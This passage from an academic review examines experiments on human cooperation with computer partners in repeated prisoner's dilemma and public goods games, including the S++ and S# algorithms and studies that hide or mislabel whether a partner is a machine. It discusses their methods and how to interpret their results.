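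Participants cooperated more when δ was higher. Students in the first sample opened with cooperation in 9.5 percent of supergames at δ = 0.1 and 76 percent at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues used Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates for games between people to calculate that the same change in δ would raise cooperation only from 46 to 56 percent among beginners, and from 16 to 63 percent after 25 supergames. They conclude that disclosure reduced uncertainty about the partner. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group that played people for the same payoffs. Online workers' cooperation rose from 26 to 74 percent, about as much as predicted for experienced players facing other people.

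First-round errors were most common at δ = 0.33 and 0.4, just below the threshold. At 0.4, more than half of the participants in the first two samples opened with cooperation. This was probably a miscalculation, though in a study with human partners an experimenter could easily have taken it for kindness. Opening with cooperation at 0.4 costs nine points on average, or about two cents after accounting for the one-in-four chance of payment. But low stakes cannot explain all the errors. At δ = 0.85, opening with defection costs 210 points, or about 53 cents on the same basis, and the 2025 students still did so in 22 percent of supergames.

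Duffy and colleagues attribute the errors to inattention. In their model, a participant combines a noisy estimate of the gain from cooperating with a default expectation formed outside the laboratory. The estimate gets a weight of σ² ÷ (σ² + σᵢ²), where σ² is the variance of the default expectation and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise in participant i's estimate, and the default gets the rest. People who work out the incentives less precisely therefore rely more on their default. Consistent with this, students who scored four or less out of seven on a test of reflective reasoning cooperated more if they described themselves as patient, although only δ should have mattered. This relationship was only marginally significant among online workers with low scores, and self-described patience made no clear difference among high scorers.

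### Sniping

A participant who knew when each supergame would end could cooperate until the last round and then defect, earning 120 points in that round when the computer could no longer retaliate. In the first two samples, this would have earned 4,680 points over the 24 supergames, compared with 4,050 for the best policy. Participants did not know the lengths, but many seem to have tried to guess them. Among the first group of students, 78 percent switched from cooperation to defection and then kept defecting in at least one supergame, as did 69 percent of the online workers. Duffy and colleagues originally called this "sniping", a term for last-second bids in online auctions, but renamed it "end-timing" in later versions of the paper.

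One student in the 2025 sessions did this with unusual regularity. At δ = 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8, supergames last three, four and five rounds on average, and the student first defected in that round whenever a game reached it. At 0.85, where the average is 6.7 rounds, the first defection came in round six or seven. One supergame at 0.8 ended in the round when the student defected, which gained 45 points. The next one lasted 15 rounds, and the student earned 720 points instead of the 1,125 that constant cooperation would have brought.

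At δ = 0.8, a player who has reached round five can expect four more rounds, the same number as after round one. It is therefore a mistake to use the average length to predict when the game will end.

Random termination removes the commonly known last round that backward induction needs, but participants can still form their own beliefs about which round will be last. Someone convinced that the game will stop in round five has reason to cooperate for four rounds and then defect. Experimenters usually cannot isolate this reasoning in games between people, because a player may also defect for fear that the partner is about to defect. This computer never defects first, so that fear cannot explain a player's switch to defection.

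The averages only partly support this reading. Among the first students, cooperation was about 19 percentage points lower in round four than in round one, after controlling for δ and for earlier defections in the same supergame. Among online workers, it fell clearly only in round five, by 13 points. In the 2025 sessions, with similar controls, cooperation was 7 to 13 points higher in rounds two to five than in round one. The evidence for sniping in those sessions comes from individual sequences of choices.

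### Could something else explain the late defections?

If sniping were simply confusion, the people who did it most should also have made the plainest error, cooperating after they had defected. Duffy and colleagues checked this in the first student sample. Only one of the seven students who appeared to snipe in at least seven supergames ever made that error, as did seven of the 22 who appeared to snipe in five or six. As the students gained experience between the first and second halves of the session, the share of their supergames with apparent sniping rose from 10 to 14 percent, while the share with a return to cooperation fell from 8 to 4 percent.

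Some of the late defections, however, are probably not sniping. A participant who cooperates by mistake at δ = 0.4 and notices in round two should switch to defection, and would then be counted as a sniper. In the first student sample, the pattern was more common at 0.4 (34 percent of supergames longer than one round) than at 0.67 (21 percent). Someone who defected once by pressing the wrong button and then sensibly kept defecting would also be counted. Neither kind of mistake explains why a person would repeatedly defect around the average length of a game when δ is high.

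Duffy and colleagues did not measure boredom, which could also increase over a session. But no supergame in the first two samples lasted more than five rounds, and defecting did not end a game any sooner. Boredom would also give people a reason to switch back and forth, but switching became less common. Risk aversion does not fit well either. It can make defection more attractive, but it would do so from the first round onwards. In the 2025 sessions, attitudes to risk, measured with a paid lottery task, did not predict sniping.

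Duffy and colleagues' preferred explanation is a form of the gambler's fallacy, in which people believe that a game is more likely to stop because it has not stopped yet. They inferred this from behaviour and did not ask participants how likely they thought another round was. Participants may instead have suspected that the experimenter would cut long games short. Asking them to estimate the chance of another round before each decision would help distinguish a mistaken belief from a gamble, but it might also make them think more about the ending.

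Luck may have encouraged the habit. Everyone in the first two samples played supergames of the same lengths, and 17 percent of the students did not follow the best policy but earned at least as much as it would have. So Duffy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a substantial minority earned more than theory predicts by timing their defections. Nobody did so in the 2025 sessions, which had longer and more variable games, and the latest abstract no longer includes the claim.

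Sniping was an unexpected finding in the original experiment. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2025) preregistered the follow-up as *Subject Characteristics and Play of Repeated Games*. Their plan lists choices in all rounds as an outcome but does not predict when people would defect. There is good evidence that sniping occurs, but its cause and frequency are less certain.

### What full disclosure gains and loses

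Experimenters who fully disclose a robot's strategy don't need to deceive participants, as some have done. In a 1983 experiment that Duffy and colleagues describe, Murnighan and Roth told participants that they would play a different individual in each of three sessions, but everyone actually played the experimenter, who followed either tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Participants who believed the description still had to work out how their opponent played, so an early defection could have been a reasonable precaution. When participants know the strategy, the experimenter can classify the same defection as an error without guessing what they believed.

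Studies that compare human and AI partners can use this error rate as a baseline. If around 40 percent of decisions are wrong when the partner is completely predictable, experimenters should not attribute every unprofitable choice to trust, spite or goodwill.

The disadvantage of this design is that it removes much of what makes cooperation social. Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had 58 two-person teams play against each other at δ = 0.9 and analysed the messages between teammates. Teams often began by always defecting because they feared that their opponents would defect. They later tried cooperating first, hoping their opponents would follow. Neither motive makes sense against a computer that always starts by cooperating and can't be persuaded to forgive. An experiment with such a partner therefore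 can't show whether people trust a machine or try to win back its cooperation.

Duffy and colleagues also assume that participants feel no altruism towards a computer. Their data are consistent with this, since participants' self-reported altruism did not predict how much they cooperated. But the payoff table also showed points for the computer, and the instructions did not explain whether anyone would receive them.

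Experimenters can disclose a strategy in full only if they can write it down, as they can with grim trigger in a few lines. If the partner is a language model or a program that learns during the game, they can truthfully disclose what it is and perhaps its objective, but participants will still have to guess its next move.

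## Concealing a learning algorithm, then mislabelling it: two experiments from 2018 and 2019

Experimenters can control what participants know about a program's identity even when the program learns as it plays, as two teams with some members in common did. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, hid whether the partner was a person or an algorithm. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, told some participants with a human partner that they were playing an algorithm, and some with an algorithm that they were playing a person.

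### How S++ and S# work

Crandall and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could learn to cooperate with people in games it had not been designed for. They compared 25 existing algorithms in simulated games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Only S++ was among the top performers on all six measures at every game length. It tends to establish cooperation within relatively few rounds, whereas many learning algorithms need thousands, far more than a participant could play.

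S++ chooses among a set of strategies, called experts, which it computes from the payoff table. Some experts keep offering a particular compromise. Others offer a compromise but punish a partner who departs from it, until the departure has cost the partner more than it gained. The set also includes an expert that guards against the worst outcome and one that learns the best response to the partner. S++ has a target for its average payoff per round, called the aspiration level (α), and considers only experts that could reach it. It follows one of them for m rounds and then updates the target:

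new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R.

R is the average payoff over those m rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the target changes. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, a target that starts at 3 falls to 2.8 after m rounds of mutual defection if λᵐ is 0.9. After enough rounds like these, experts that aim for less than the mutual-cooperation payoff also qualify.

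S# (pronounced "S sharp") is S++ with the ability to exchange messages. Before each round, it can send messages that propose a plan, threaten punishment, praise the partner or complain about a defection, depending on the expert it is following. If the partner proposes an acceptable plan, S# prioritises experts that fit that plan. It stops sending messages if the partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, and it gives less weight to proposals from a partner who doesn't carry them out. When the game allows no messages, S# and S++ are identical.

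### Three studies with people

Across three studies, 220 participants played 472 games. In the first study, people played four different games, each lasting at least 50 rounds, with other people, S++ or a simpler learning algorithm. S++ and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with each other either. Another study used a game in which two players divide a set of blocks. An early version of S#, which could not respond to messages, earned substantially more when it could send them.

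In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games with each other and with S#, without knowing when each game would end. The games were the prisoner's dilemma; Chicken, in which both players do badly if neither gives way; and the Alternator game, in which players do best by taking turns at the larger payoff. The interface hid the partner's identity, and players could exchange messages in some conditions. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether the pair was two people or a person and S#.

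Pairs of S# algorithms cooperated more than pairs of humans or human–S# pairs. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to many people abandoning established cooperation, which almost always reduced their own earnings, and to a sizable share breaking some of their promises.

Participants had the same information about every partner, so any difference between human partners and S# must come from how they played and what messages they sent. The study therefore shows that S#'s behaviour could draw about as much cooperation as people's. It does not measure the machine penalty, because no one was told that their partner was a machine.

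Participants could still guess whether their partner was human. Crandall and colleagues asked them afterwards, and found no significant difference in how often they judged S# and real people to be human. This is the right comparison for a hidden partner. If participants judge 60 percent of both people and algorithms to be human, their guesses do not distinguish between them, even though 40 percent of those with a human partner are wrong. But a small study can miss a real difference. With two groups of 36 independent judgements, the difference would have to be about 23 percentage points to be statistically significant.

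Equal guesses also don't show how participants behave when they are unsure. In experiments that PsyPost described in March 2026, people who did not know whether their partner was a human or a machine behaved as they would with a human. If the same was true with S#, hiding the partner's identity had nearly the same effect as labelling it human, without the experimenters having to lie.

### Pay and instructions in a companion experiment

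Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, describe the instructions and payment for a related experiment with S#. In Abu Dhabi, 96 people each played four games of 50 rounds. They knew their pay would be proportional to their points, and the screen showed how much they had earned so far. Most received between $15 and $25. The experimenters did not reveal the number of rounds, to avoid an end-game effect.

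The instructions in the companion experiment said that the partner in each game could be a robot or a human, but every partner was an algorithm. The same statement would have been true in the final study by Crandall and colleagues, where participants played both people and S#. Suggesting that a partner might be human when none was goes beyond withholding the partner's identity and comes close to deception.

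### What gives a machine away

A program can reply instantly, while people take varying amounts of time. In the games with messages, players saw their partner's message only after sending their own, and they also chose their moves simultaneously. This hides how quickly a fast partner responds. But a participant who never has to wait may still become suspicious, since a human partner would sometimes be slower. Researchers can address this by delaying the program's replies by amounts drawn from real players' response times, or by showing every result after the same fixed interval. *The Influence of Trust Score on Cooperative Behavior* (2019), a laboratory study of repeated games, likewise removed response times as a clue to the partner's identity.

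Wording is another clue, and Crandall and colleagues controlled it by giving people the same list of messages as S#. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the same study, gives the number of messages as 19. A shared list rules out spelling mistakes, jokes and personal details as clues, but the choice of messages can still distinguish a person from a program. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. Participants apparently did not treat hostility as a sign of a machine.

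Oudah and colleagues gave participants more freedom, letting them write up to 30 messages of their own per game while encouraging them to use five preset messages for proposing plans and responding to them. They gave the algorithms several phrasings for most types of message, including informal ones with "u" for "you", and sometimes had them send nothing. A computerised voice read the partner's messages aloud, so a human partner would have sounded like a machine too. Participants were not allowed to reveal their identity or try to find out their partner's. A single personal question could otherwise have exposed the algorithm, which was built to respond to proposals, not to hold a conversation.

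No interface can hide the partner's moves. A program playing tit-for-tat would be easy to recognise over 50 rounds. S++ is less predictable because it can change strategy when its earnings fall short of its target. However, it rarely abandons established cooperation, and S# usually does what it has announced. This reliability could also reveal that the partner is a machine. Experimenters could make the algorithm occasionally defect at random, but they would be testing a different and probably less cooperative partner.

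The physical setting also has to be plausible. Oudah and colleagues recruited participants in groups of four and arranged the computers so that participants could not see each other, so each could believe that one of the others was the partner. *What's in an accent?* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants and a partner named pictures for each other. The researcher pretended to prepare the partner, leaving the room to "get the partner ready" before telling participants whether it was a human or a computer. Because the researcher did this in both conditions, the pretence could not explain a difference between them.

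### What preset messages leave out

Giving people and the algorithm the same list of messages helps conceal the algorithm, but it also limits people to what the algorithm can express. Crandall and colleagues can therefore conclude that S# did as well as people using the same list, but not that it would match people who can talk freely.

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, show how much free conversation can raise players' earnings. Twenty pairs of people played 15 rounds of a game in which they took turns picking blocks worth money. They did not know the number of rounds in advance and were paid what they earned. The ten pairs who could talk earned an average of $1.08 per person per round, compared with $0.67 for the ten who could not communicate. None of the silent pairs managed to alternate who got the most valuable set of blocks,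 which was the most profitable fair arrangement.

Many of the talking pairs worked out the best arrangement together. In one pair, a player kept taking the best set until the other wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation would help, and then tried it. They took turns from the next round on. A preset message proposing alternation could help participants by making them aware of that option, but participants limited to preset messages could not explain a calculation or soften a threat. The study had no condition in which people used preset messages, so it can't show which effect is larger.

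Oudah and colleagues tested polite, neutral, insulting and silent versions of their algorithms. The silent version drew less cooperation and earned less than any of the others, including the insulting one. Results for S# therefore may not apply to S++, which plays without messages.

### Crossing the actual and the stated partner

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used S++ to measure what the label itself does. They recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another participant or S++. The experimenters varied the stated partner independently of the actual partner, which produced four groups:

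| Actual partner | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| S++ | 160 people | 188 people |

An experiment without deception could use only the 170 people who knew they had a human partner and the 188 who knew they had a bot. The other two groups make it possible to separate the effect of the label from that of the partner's play. If C(actual, stated) is the cooperation rate in each group, the honest comparison consists of two parts:

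C(human, human) − C(bot, bot) = [C(human, human) − C(human, bot)] + [C(human, bot) − C(bot, bot)].

The first bracket is the effect of the label when the partner is actually human. The second is the effect of replacing a person with S++ when everyone has been told the partner is a bot.

Participants cooperated in 46 percent of decisions with S++ and 41 percent with human partners, averaged over both labels. Disclosing that S++ was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. If the label had exactly the same effect with human partners, these averages would imply roughly the following rates:

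| Actual partner | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 36% |
| S++ | 51% | 41% |

These figures are reconstructed, but they show why the design is useful. Under either label, S++ gets five percentage points more cooperation than a person. Comparing only truthfully labelled partners, with 46 percent for the person and 41 percent for S++, would suggest the opposite, because the label has a larger effect than the algorithm's better play.

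The main statistical model included no interaction between label and partner type. It assumed that the label had the same effect whether the partner was a person or a bot, so it did not test whether people penalise an actual bot more than a person mislabelled as one.

The advantage of S++ also depended on the length of the game. Cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with S++ stayed roughly constant. The five-point gap is an average over the whole game, and a much shorter experiment might have shown no advantage. When participants were told truthfully whether their partner was a bot or a human, cooperation with the bot started lower and eventually caught up only because cooperation between people had fallen.

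Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty without deception. They told another 190 participants that the partner was a bot but that, according to data, people did better if they treated it "as if it were a human." These participants behaved essentially like those who were told only that it was a bot. The advice had some support, since participants who cooperated more also earned more with bots (a correlation of 0.58), but a cooperative partner could have raised both cooperation and earnings. The failure of this one message is weak evidence that no truthful message would work. Participants may have doubted the advice, or understood it and still preferred to defect against a machine.

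### The label's effect in the first three rounds

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues analysed the first three rounds separately. The table converts their estimates into percentage points for a participant who would cooperate half the time if told that the partner was a bot. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Round | Estimate (standard error) | Added cooperation with a human label |
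|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 (0.15) | 3 points (−4 to 10) |
| 2 | 0.47 (0.16) | 12 points (4 to 19) |
| 3 | 0.40 (0.16) | 10 points (2 to 17) |

The effect was statistically significant in rounds two and three but not in round one. This could mean that people gave both kinds of partner the same initial chance and then judged the bot more harshly. The analysis of rounds two and three accounted for how often the partner had already cooperated, so the label mattered even when partners had behaved similarly.

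However, the confidence interval for round one extends to ten points, about the size of the effect over the whole game, so the result does not rule out an effect of the label in that round. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew between the first round and the second.

### When the partner reacts to the label's effects

Only the first decision is unaffected by the partner's play. After that, a participant who cooperates less because of the label may cause the partner to cooperate less, which gives the participant a further reason to defect.

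The problem is worse when the actual partner is human, because the partner has also been given a label. Suppose that both people in a pair think they are playing a bot, and that this belief directly lowers each person's cooperation by four points. Suppose too that each person's cooperation falls by half a point for every point that the partner's falls. The total drop for each person, x, is then

x = 4 + 0.5x, which gives x = 8.

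The experimenter observes an eight-point effect, but only four of those points are the direct effect of the label. If only one participant had the bot label, that person's cooperation would fall by about 5.3 points. Both versions measure a real effect, but neither measures the direct effect alone.

S++ also reacts to its partner's play. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell as participants defected. It fell further when the experimenters had disclosed that S++ was a bot. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so participants who knew it was a bot probably faced a less cooperative partner in the later rounds, even though the same algorithm played under both labels.

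Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the experiment. A company that wants to know how a disclosed bot will perform over 50 rounds should include these reactions, because they would also occur in practice, but a researcher who wants to measure prejudice against machines should exclude them. The second round is a useful compromise. By then, the participant has seen one move by the partner, but the partner made it before seeing anything the participant did. In games with S++, the label could not have influenced that first move. By round three, the participant has also seen the partner's second move, which may be a response to the participant's first.

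Experimenters can also use a partner that cannot react. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people hold written conversations designed to build closeness. People or a language model had written the partner's responses in advance. In emotionally engaging conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to human partners, as long as the AI was labelled as human. Because the responses were already written, the label must have changed how participants received them. But this method would not suit a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the partner must be able to retaliate.

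### Who played with whom

The article describes assignment to the four groups as random, but its reporting summary gives a fixed pattern based on sign-up order. The first two people played each other, the third played a bot, and the pattern then repeated. Sign-up order is probably unrelated to how cooperative someone is, but it could affect how long they wait. A participant who needs a human partner has to wait for the next person to arrive, while one assigned to a bot can start immediately. Unless the website disguised this difference, the wait could have hinted at whether the partner was a human or a bot, and impatient people could have dropped out of the human condition more often. The summary reports that 56 people dropped out or declined to take part, but it doesn't give their reasons or divide them by condition.

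The pattern also does not match the final numbers. It would put two-thirds of participants in human pairs, but 350 people played with humans and 348 with bots. Dropouts and exclusions are too few to account for this, so the experimenters must have assigned some participants differently. They collected data in five sessions between December 2017 and January 2018. If some sessions had a larger share of bots, differences between sessions could have affected the comparison between 46 and 41 percent.

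The estimate of the label's effect is less vulnerable to this problem, because it comes from comparing people who had the same kind of actual partner. It would still be affected if the experimenters had assigned the labels unevenly across sessions.

### Remembering a label and believing it

After the game, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked participants to recall what they had been told about their partner. Ten failed, and the researchers excluded them and their partners, removing 20 data points. This check identifies people who missed or forgot the instruction, but not those who remembered it and thought it was false, such as a participant who recalled the word "bot" but was certain the partner was a person.

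Disbelief makes the effect of a label look smaller than the effect of the belief it is meant to create. If believing that the partner is human changes everyone's cooperation by the same amount, then

observed label effect = (h − b) × effect of the belief,

where h is the share of people with the human label who believe the partner is human, and b is the share with the bot label who believe it anyway. If h is 80 percent and b is 20 percent, an observed effect of ten points implies that the belief is worth almost 17 points. With perfect belief, it would be worth only ten. A recall check cannot distinguish these cases.

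Participants' belief in a label may also depend on who their partner actually is. If they disbelieved the human label more often when the partner was a bot than when it was a person, the label would appear to help bots less than people, even if participants who believed it responded in the same way to both.

A better check is to ask participants how likely they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, that their partner was a person, and to report the answers separately for all four groups. Asking during the game could create suspicion, so experimenters usually ask after the last round, before they reveal the truth. But by then the partner's behaviour may have influenced the answer. A participant whose partner kept defecting might conclude that it was a machine, and researchers could then mistake a belief formed in response to the game for a cause of how the participant played.

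Experimenters should be careful about excluding people who say they did not believe the label. If participants with uncooperative partners are more likely to express doubt, excluding doubters tends to remove the least successful pairs. It can also remove different kinds of people from each group and undo the balance that random assignment was meant to create. It is safer to report the result for everyone first, then show whether it changes without the doubters.

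## Telling people that human partners are machines: the public goods experiment of Makovi and co-authors

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separated the effect of a label from the effect of the partner's play, but half of their participants faced an algorithm that adjusted to defection. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game in which every group consisted of four people. They truthfully told some groups that all the players were human, and told each person in the other groups that their three partners were machines. Because people made all the decisions under both labels, a difference in contributions cannot come from how a program plays.

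The experiment used false information about the partner, announced a maximum number of rounds and tied pay to performance. Makovi and colleagues ran it between December 2021 and November 2022, finishing a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The instructions described machines as "computer programs that make decisions", and participants may have imagined something much simpler than a current language model.

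### The gap in five versions of the game

The 1,988 participants, all US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, played 20 rounds with the same partners. In each round, every player received 20 units and decided how many to put into a shared account. The software multiplied the total in the account by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four players. The table shows how the five conditions differed, and how many more units people contributed per round when they believed their partners were human. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

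| Condition | What participants could do after each round | People | Gap, out of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | See the group's total | 684 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Feedback | See each player's contribution | 328 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward | See contributions and reward partners | 328 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punishment | See contributions and punish partners | 324 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Both | See contributions and reward or punish partners | 324 | −1.5 to 2.3 |

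Rewarding or punishing a partner cost a participant 4 units. A reward gave the partner 12 units, and a punishment took 12 away. When both were available, a participant could either reward or punish each partner in a round.

The machine penalty appeared in every condition except the one with both rewards and punishments, where Makovi and colleagues found no credible evidence of a gap. In the baseline, the penalty was about 3 units, or 16 percent of what a player could contribute. Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions above the baseline, but they did so whether partners were labelled human or machine, so the gap remained.

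The interval still allows for a gap of about 2 units, so this does not prove that the gap was zero. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the gap with both options was 3.7 units smaller than with rewards alone (1.0 to 6.3) and 2.2 units smaller than with punishment alone (−0.3 to 4.7), though the second difference could be due to chance.

Makovi and colleagues also compared the condition with both reward and punishment to the two single-option conditions pooled together. Having both options raised contributions to supposed machines by a statistically significant 1.8 units, while contributions to supposed humans fell by 1 unit, which was not significant. If that fall is real, about a third of the narrowing of the gap between supposed humans and supposed machines came from people cooperating less with partners they believed were human.

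### What a contribution cost

Twenty units were worth $0.10. A player who contributed all of them added 32 units to the shared pool and got 8 back, so keeping them gained 12 units, or six cents. Over 20 rounds, each player earned $2.00 if nobody contributed and $3.20 if everyone contributed everything. Between these limits,

average bonus = $2.00 + $0.06 × average contribution per round.

Makovi and colleagues report an average bonus of $3.20 in the baseline condition. Under these rules, an average that high would require every player to contribute everything in every round, which cannot have happened because contributions differed between partners labelled as humans and those labelled as machines. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. In the other conditions, players started with an extra 50 units, worth $0.25. If those units counted towards the bonus, the average of $2.95 in the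 feedback condition implies contributions of about 12 units per round, which is plausible.

Each reward gave the recipient 12 units and each punishment took 12 away, the same amount a player gained by contributing nothing instead of everything. If contributing everything brought one extra reward, the player broke even, and with two extra rewards the player came out ahead.

Exchanging rewards could also earn a group more than contributing to the public good. If all four players rewarded each other in a round, each spent 12 units and received 36. This net gain of 24 units was twice what each gained when everyone contributed fully.

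Bonuses are therefore a poor guide to how much people contributed. The average bonus was $4.21 with rewards alone, $3.05 with punishment alone and $3.83 with both. Participants gave fewer rewards when they could also punish, which by a rough calculation cost each of them about 50 cents. People earned less in the condition that closed the gap in contributions than they did with rewards alone.

### How the combination may have worked

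Each group had 240 opportunities to reward or punish, since four players could each act towards three partners in each of 20 rounds. The table shows how often participants used them.

| | Supposed humans | Supposed machines |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, when only rewards were available | 73% | 47% |
| Rewards, when both were available | 46% | 31% |
| Punishments, when only punishments were available | 2% | 4% |
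| Punishments, when both were available | 3% | 4% |

These rates do not explain why the gap closed. Participants still rewarded supposed machines less often when they had both options, and they hardly ever punished anyone.

Makovi and colleagues found a more promising explanation in how people reacted to rewards. When partners could reward but not punish, people who received two or three rewards from supposed humans kept their contributions steady. Those who received as many rewards from supposed machines reduced their next contribution, as if testing whether they could get the same rewards for less. This difference disappeared when partners could also punish. The possibility of punishment may have discouraged such tests, even though punishment was rare.

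This fits a suggestion by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. But Makovi and colleagues looked for this explanation only after seeing the pattern in their data, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. To test the explanation, researchers would have to predict the pattern before running a new experiment.

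The combination may also work differently in other games. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 people. (The study appeared in *Science* in 2026 as *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*.) Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players could give in the first wave of experiments. Its effect on group earnings ranged from a 43 percent improvement to a 44 percent reduction. Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of this effect, and Makovi and colleagues did not let their participants chat.

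### The announced maximum of 40 rounds

Makovi and colleagues told participants that the activity would take a maximum of 40 rounds. This was true, but it left out that the experimenters had already decided to stop everyone after 20 rounds to avoid end-game effects.

In theory, a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough for backward induction to apply. But participants in round 20 had no reason to think it was the last, and anyone who planned to stop contributing just before round 40 never got the chance. The data therefore contain no collapse in contributions at a known end.

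As with an unknown ending, participants still had to guess how long the game would last. Someone who expected the full 40 rounds would have overestimated the stakes, because full cooperation would then have earned $6.40 instead of $3.20. Such guesses could bias the comparison if they differed between the labels. Experimenters could check for this difference by asking participants after the game how many rounds they had expected.

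Alsobay and colleagues showed participants the total number of rounds in some of their games and hid it in others. But all participants had to confirm beforehand that they understood the game could last between 5 and 50 minutes, so even those who did not see the number of rounds knew roughly when the game had to be over.

### One label for the whole group

In the groups with the machine label, all four people believed that their partners were machines. The gap therefore includes both the direct effect of the label and the players' reactions to one another's lower contributions. The same would be true if two people each thought they were playing a bot.

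Contributions in the first round would give the closest measure of the direct effect, but Makovi and colleagues' estimates average over all 20 rounds. An experimenter could also show the machine label to only one person per group. The other three would then react only to that person's behaviour, but the experimenter would need about four times as many groups to observe the same number of people who see the label.

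The recruitment schedule is a more serious weakness. Makovi and colleagues recruited for different conditions on different days and treated this as random assignment of both the labels and the options to reward and punish. If more cooperative people happened to sign up on the days with the human label, the experimenters could mistake that difference for a machine penalty. They found no meaningful differences between conditions in age, income or other background characteristics, but people with similar backgrounds can still differ in how cooperative they are.

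This problem is unlikely to explain the machine penalty as a whole, because the schedule would have had to favour the human label in four separate conditions. It could more easily explain why the gap disappeared, since that result depends on a single condition, the one with both options, which started later than some of the others. Midway through the punishment condition, Makovi and colleagues added a question about reasons for leaving. Everyone in the condition with both options saw that question, so recruitment for that condition can't have begun before then.

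Some participants may not have believed what they were told about their partners. They spent up to ten minutes in a waiting room until their group was complete, and during the game the screen showed how many members had already decided. Someone told that all three partners were programs might have wondered why they took so long. Makovi and colleagues point out that participants who expect researchers to deceive them may also suspect that supposed humans are really machines. The article doesn't report how many participants believed the descriptions, so readers can't tell how much such doubts reduced the gap.

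### When a participant leaves

Online participants sometimes leave in the middle of a game, which affects everyone else in a group game. Makovi and colleagues replaced anyone who left with an actual bot so that the others could finish and be paid. They then excluded the whole group from the analysis.

The replacement also protected the cover story. In a group with the machine label, a player who vanished would have been hard to explain, since a program does not get bored and leave. In groups with the human label, however, replacing a player made the label false.

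Excluding these groups keeps bots out of the data, but it can bias the results if the people who leave differ between conditions. Makovi and colleagues checked whether punishment made people leave. Four people left after being punished in the punishment condition, and nine did in the condition with both options. Only one of them gave pay as the reason, so punishment probably caused few departures.

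The same figures suggest that many people left for other reasons. The four were 2 percent of all departures in the punishment condition, and the nine were 3 percent in the other, which implies around 200 and 300 departures. The analysis includes 324 people in each of these conditions. If people who thought they were playing with machines lost interest sooner, for example, the groups that remained under that label could be unusually cooperative, and the measured gap would be too small. Readers would need the number of departures under each label to assess this.

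Mutzner and colleagues ended the game for the whole group if anyone left, and paid the remaining players only the fixed fee. Of the 310 people who began their experiment, 246 completed the public goods game. With this method, experimenters don't have to replace players who leave, but they lose the group's data, and the players who stay lose their bonuses.

Alsobay and colleagues removed the player and let the others continue. They excluded only games that had started with more than 18 percent of the intended players missing. However, removing a player changes the incentives. In a four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed unit returns 0.40 units to every player. With three players it returns 0.53, so a player loses less by contributing.

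In their case, a stricter rule that also counted later departures would have excluded another 52 of the 752 games and barely changed the average effects of punishment. This is reassuring for large groups, which can lose a player without changing much. It is less reassuring for a group of four where the label describes three of the players, because losing one player removes a quarter of the group.

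### One machine among three people

Makovi and colleagues found a clear gap when people believed that all of their partners were machines. Mutzner and colleagues, who put one program in each group of three people, found almost no gap when the label applied only to that partner. Under both labels, the program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

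Under both labels, contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens out of 100 and fell to between 30 and 40 over ten rounds. The estimated difference between the labels was half a token. In the revised version of the study, Mutzner and colleagues conclude that contributions under the two labels were equivalent to within five tokens. The baseline gap in Makovi and colleagues' experiment was 12 to 20 tokens on the same scale, so the two results differ.

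The limit of five tokens is probably too strict, for two reasons. Mutzner and colleagues' main model holds constant what the participant and the others contributed in the previous round, so it omits any effect the label had already had on those contributions. By a rough calculation, a lasting difference of six or seven tokens would also fit their data. The model also treats the members of a group as independent, even though they influenced each other, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Even so, a gap as large as the one Makovi and colleagues found is unlikely.

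Mutzner and colleagues conclude that the group's behaviour mattered and the label did not. Participants contributed more after rounds in which the others had contributed more. But the experimenters controlled only one part of the group's behaviour, the program's strategy, and it made no clear difference. Average contributions were similar whether the program contributed everything or nothing, even though contributing everything gave each participant 37.5 tokens more per round. The link between participants' contributions may partly reflect shared experiences, such as a good or bad start.

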